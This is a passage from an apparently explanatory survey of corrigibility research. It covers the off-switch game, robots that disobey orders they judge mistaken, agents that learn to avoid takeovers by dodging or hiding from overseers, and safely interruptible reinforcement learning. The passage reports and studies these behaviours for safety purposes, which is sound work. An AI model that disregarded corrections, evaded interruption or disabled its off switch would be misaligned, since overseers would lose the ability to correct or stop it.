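where σ is the same squashing function that PHIL uses and *a_robot* is what the robot would do now. If her action is worth 0.9 and the robot's 0.3, the target is σ(0.6), or 0.65. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.35.

The gate therefore filters corrections only mildly. With a reward of 1 for success, values should mostly lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. A correction that is terrible according to the value estimate still gets more than a third of the weight of an excellent one. A separate term pulls the gate towards 0 in situations where nobody has taken over.

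Mo and colleagues compared versions of the system on the bell task.

| Version | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 2.4 s |
| Gate trained towards 0.5 wherever people took over | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere | 76% | 2.4 s |
| No learning from the task reward | 34% | 7.0 s |

Comparing the values of the two actions made the robot faster but no more successful. Limiting the influence of corrections to the kinds of situation in which people had made them helped more, and the task reward mattered most.

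A test with a sandbag gives better evidence that OHP-RL tolerates imprecise help. The operators stopped guiding the robot back towards the task and only moved it away from danger. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a method that partly imitates corrections fell from 66% to 30%.

The bell example also shows a weakness in using the reward to judge corrections. If a sideways approach rings the bell quickly and rarely tips it over, its estimated value will be high, and the gate will give less weight to the operator's objection. The system would then discount her objections most when she knows something that the reward leaves out.

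| Method | What it uses to judge help | Task reward it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TS2C | The value lost if the teacher does not step in | Speed, distance and arrival |
| ROVE | The progress that follows each action | Success or failure, and time taken |
| Max-Q selective imitation | The value of the recorded action against the robot's own | Rewards earned in recorded attempts |
| OHP-RL | The difference in value between the two actions | Success |

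All four methods depend on a task reward. They can protect an agent from an overseer who is wrong about how to reach the goal, provided that the reward describes what she wants. They cannot help when the agent learns the goal only from her corrections, as in TAMER, COACH and RLIF, because there is no separate score to show that a correction is mistaken. The agent could still look for corrections that contradict each other, or compare several overseers. This would expose lapses of attention and personal quirks, but not a false belief that all the overseers share.

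## When should an agent follow a correction that may be mistaken?

An overseer may correct an agent by mistake, and an agent that has seen many of her corrections may be able to recognize the error. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what a robot can gain by disregarding some of its orders, and when doing so makes the outcome worse.

### The order and the preference behind it

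In their model, the overseer orders an action at each step, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Both want to maximise the same reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed or noise, like the path scores in Bajcsy and colleagues' method. The overseer knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. As in Bobu and colleagues' model, she favours better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. She orders each action with a probability proportional to

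e^(reward / β)

Here a higher β means more mistakes. For most of their results, Milli and colleagues treat each step as a separate choice with no effect on later ones.

Suppose a user orders a delivery robot each day to take either a quiet route or a fast one. She orders the route she prefers 80% of the time, and the robot's model includes this rate but starts with even odds on which route that is. After nine orders for the quiet route and one for the fast one, the odds are 4⁸ to 1, or 65,536 to 1, that she prefers the quiet route. If she orders the fast route the next day, that order is almost certainly a mistake. A robot that always obeys will take the route she prefers on 80% of days, while one that acts on its estimate of her preference will soon take it nearly every day.

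In the general proof, the robot uses all the orders so far to calculate the expected reward of each action, then takes the action with the highest. Following the latest order is always one of the options, so on average the robot's choice can't be worse than obeying. The two are equally good only if the latest order always has the highest expected reward. This happens when the overseer never makes a mistake, because any reward weights that fit her orders then also make the latest one the best action.

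Milli and colleagues call the extra reward the autonomy advantage. The advantage is eventually larger when the overseer makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to gain it because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when the order is right.

The proof assumes that the overseer's mistakes are random, which is generous. An overseer who wrongly thinks a corridor is slow will steer the robot away from it every time, and the robot will infer that she dislikes something about it. The weights also never change. If she came to prefer the fast route, the robot in the example would need about 13 more orders on average to return to even odds, and until then it would treat orders that reflect her new preference as mistakes.

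### When the robot's model is wrong

Averaging over every possible set of weights is often too slow, so robots commonly use the maximum likelihood estimate instead. This is the set of weights that would have made the person's orders most probable, ignoring what the robot assumed beforehand. Milli and colleagues found that this estimate is in some ways safer than averaging, which is the optimal method.

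A robot that uses the shortcut will follow the overseer's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best action. The optimal robot may refuse even the first order if its initial assumptions strongly favor another action. A wrong estimate of how often the overseer makes mistakes (β) does not affect the shortcut, because it multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can change what the optimal robot does, since that robot weighs her orders against its initial assumptions.

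Errors in the robot's list of features do more harm. In simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and it still gained the full advantage over blind obedience in the end. A robot that lacked some features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. For example, if the overseer orders a slower route so that patients can sleep, a robot whose only feature is speed will treat her order as a mistake. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues' robot arm could misread a push about a feature it lacked.

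Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first, say, ten orders and checks separately whether each one would be the best action under some weighting of its features. If the robot has enough features, nearly every order passes. If many fail, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

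The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This recommendation is based on proofs and simulated overseers, and the paper acknowledges that real people do not make mistakes the way its formula assumes.

### The off-switch game

The same research group had already studied the most drastic correction, switching the robot off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considers an action without knowing the action's value to its overseer. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

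Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2, or 1.0 on average. An overseer who always decides correctly would stop the bad action, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e

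This is more than 1.0 as long as *e* is below about 0.31. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is that the action is good.

| | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Wait for an overseer who never errs | 1.80 | 2.85 |
| Wait for an overseer who errs 10% of the time | 1.54 | 2.56 |
| Highest error rate at which waiting is better | about 0.31 | about 0.03 |

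A robot that is 95% confident its action is good gains little even from a perfect overseer, so it will act alone if the overseer makes a few mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right choice. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Their own analysis uses an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is then

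σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. If her decisions don't depend on it, S is zero, and the robot has no reason to wait for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

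### Confident and wrong

These calculations use the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose the robot is 95% confident but the true probability is 60%, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. The robot acts alone and earns 1.0 on average, but waiting would have earned 1.54. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the case for deferring weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person irrational.

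One reply is that designers should make the robot's uncertainty accurate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot overseen by an imperfect person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and warns against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. But designers can't simply add as much uncertainty as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much made a robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Accurate uncertainty is also hard to achieve when the robot's model of the overseer's preferences omits a feature she cares about.

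The agent in *The Oversight Game* (2025) repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and learns from rewards when each is better. It can therefore learn to defer without built-in doubt about what the person wants, but only if the rewards are right. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a related game that adds one penalty for asking and another for overseeing. In the example with a 60% confident robot and a 10% error rate, waiting gains 0.54, so it is worthwhile only if the two penalties total less than 0.54.

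A third answer is to keep the off switch outside the agent's control, whatever the agent estimates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with options to slow, pause or redirect the agent before stopping it. This protects the overseer's ability to correct a confident agent, but she still has to notice that something is wrong.

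### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that the robot may do better to act without waiting for the overseer's decision, even when the overseer is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Another agent writes the code, which is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which version it suits. Running the code has these values:

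| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has, so her best response is to allow the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. She then also knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

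In this game, the robot can always defer without loss if the overseer knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, extra information can, surprisingly, reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the overseer which version she has makes the robot's best policy defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect.

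Whether a capable agent should follow a correction therefore depends on what the overseer still knows that the agent does not, such as where patients are asleep. Garber and colleagues' calculation also relies on both sides understanding the game correctly. In the file example, always asking means a loss of 0.75, which a designer might accept if they doubt the assistant's model of the situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the original result, which assumes that the robot can learn what the overseer wants only from her decision. If the robot could learn this another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide.

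### What a penalty for takeovers rewards

In all these games, the robot's aim is to give the overseer what she wants, but training can produce a different aim. RLIF penalises the step before each takeover, so the robot gets more reward when she takes over less often. It can reduce takeovers by doing the task well, by avoiding the parts of the task where she steps in, or by making it harder for her to notice a problem or act on it, and the penalty does not distinguish between these.

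*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows the second possibility with a simulated lunar lander. A program stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

The paper explains this by considering all the policies that minimize takeovers. If the overseer objects only to fast descents, these include policies that land slowly and policies that never try to land. The larger the difference in task reward between the best and worst of these policies, the less information her takeovers provide about the task.

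RIFT narrows the choice by charging the robot for departing from its earlier policy. At each step it earns

−(1 if there is a takeover) − ω × (distance from the earlier policy)

where ω sets the strength of the second charge. The earlier policy knew something about landing, so the RIFT lander learned to land without triggering a stop. When the researchers instead used an earlier policy that had learned only from stops, and succeeded almost half the time, RIFT made little difference to its success rate. The information about the task has to come from somewhere other than the takeovers.

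Training could also reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the argument that this could plausibly make an agent's willingness to be corrected stable. Penalising these attempts requires the trainer to recognise them, which is hardest when they consist of hiding something from her.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The incentive remains even without the penalty, because a takeover can also reduce the robot's task reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If a shutdown earns nothing, going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant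 to protect it from the rain.

Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary switch to another policy, such as one that stops all movement, rather than as a change to what happens after the robot acts. A robot is safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it should if nobody interrupted it again. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), describes this as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

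Q-learning already has this property under certain conditions, because of the target it uses to update an action's value:

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) among the available actions)

Sarsa uses the action that comes next in practice:

r + γQ(s′, a′)

In this example, each warehouse job is a separate task, going outside earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Once the Q-learning robot has learned that carrying a box earns 1, its value for going outside is 0.9, even if an interruption stops it from carrying that day's box. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.45. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

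Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change: when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. They also prove a weaker version of the result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. That agent cannot run on a real computer, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption.

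*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later compared common algorithms in a more general setting, where something may change the agent's action before it takes effect. Agents trained with some algorithms ignored the changes completely, while others avoided, to varying degrees, changes that lowered their reward. The choice of algorithm therefore affects whether an agent learns to evade its overseer's corrections, even with the same task reward.

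### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantees for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa apply only in the limit, to a finite task in which the robot can reach any situation from any other and tries every action infinitely often. To explore enough, the robot must sometimes ignore the button. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, it ignores a press at step *t* with probability c/log t, where *c* is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot ignores about 14% of presses at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A smaller *c* lowers these figures, but a person trying to prevent an accident would want the button to work every time.

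HIL-SERL's critic updates its values much as the modified Sarsa does, but it uses a neural network, and the proof covers only values stored in a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all policy-search methods, such as REINFORCE, can easily be made safe in the same way. They also don't cover scheduled interruptions, which the robot should prepare for.

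The result assumes that the task reward is correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption. That suits the warehouse, where the rain is no reason to stop fetching boxes. But if the overseer stopped the robot because it was waking patients, the robot would go back and wake them again. Milli and colleagues' robot, by contrast, treats the overseer's orders as evidence of what she wants. A designer therefore has to decide which interruptions should teach the robot about its goal and which should not affect its learning.

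Even a robot that has finished learning can perform worse after an interruption. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using simulated drones that remember recent observations to track other aircraft they cannot always see. When a supervisor briefly took over, the drone's memory kept updating during manoeuvres that its own policy had not chosen. After the drone regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and its risk of collision was higher. One bad decision could also change the drone's flight path and so affect what it remembered next.

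Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that give the drone's memory information about the interruption. The best design reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and interruption-caused mission failures by 69%, without making uninterrupted flights worse. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in a flat plane, so these figures may not apply to real aircraft. Still, they suggest that an overseer deciding whether to take over should also consider the state the agent will be in when she returns control.
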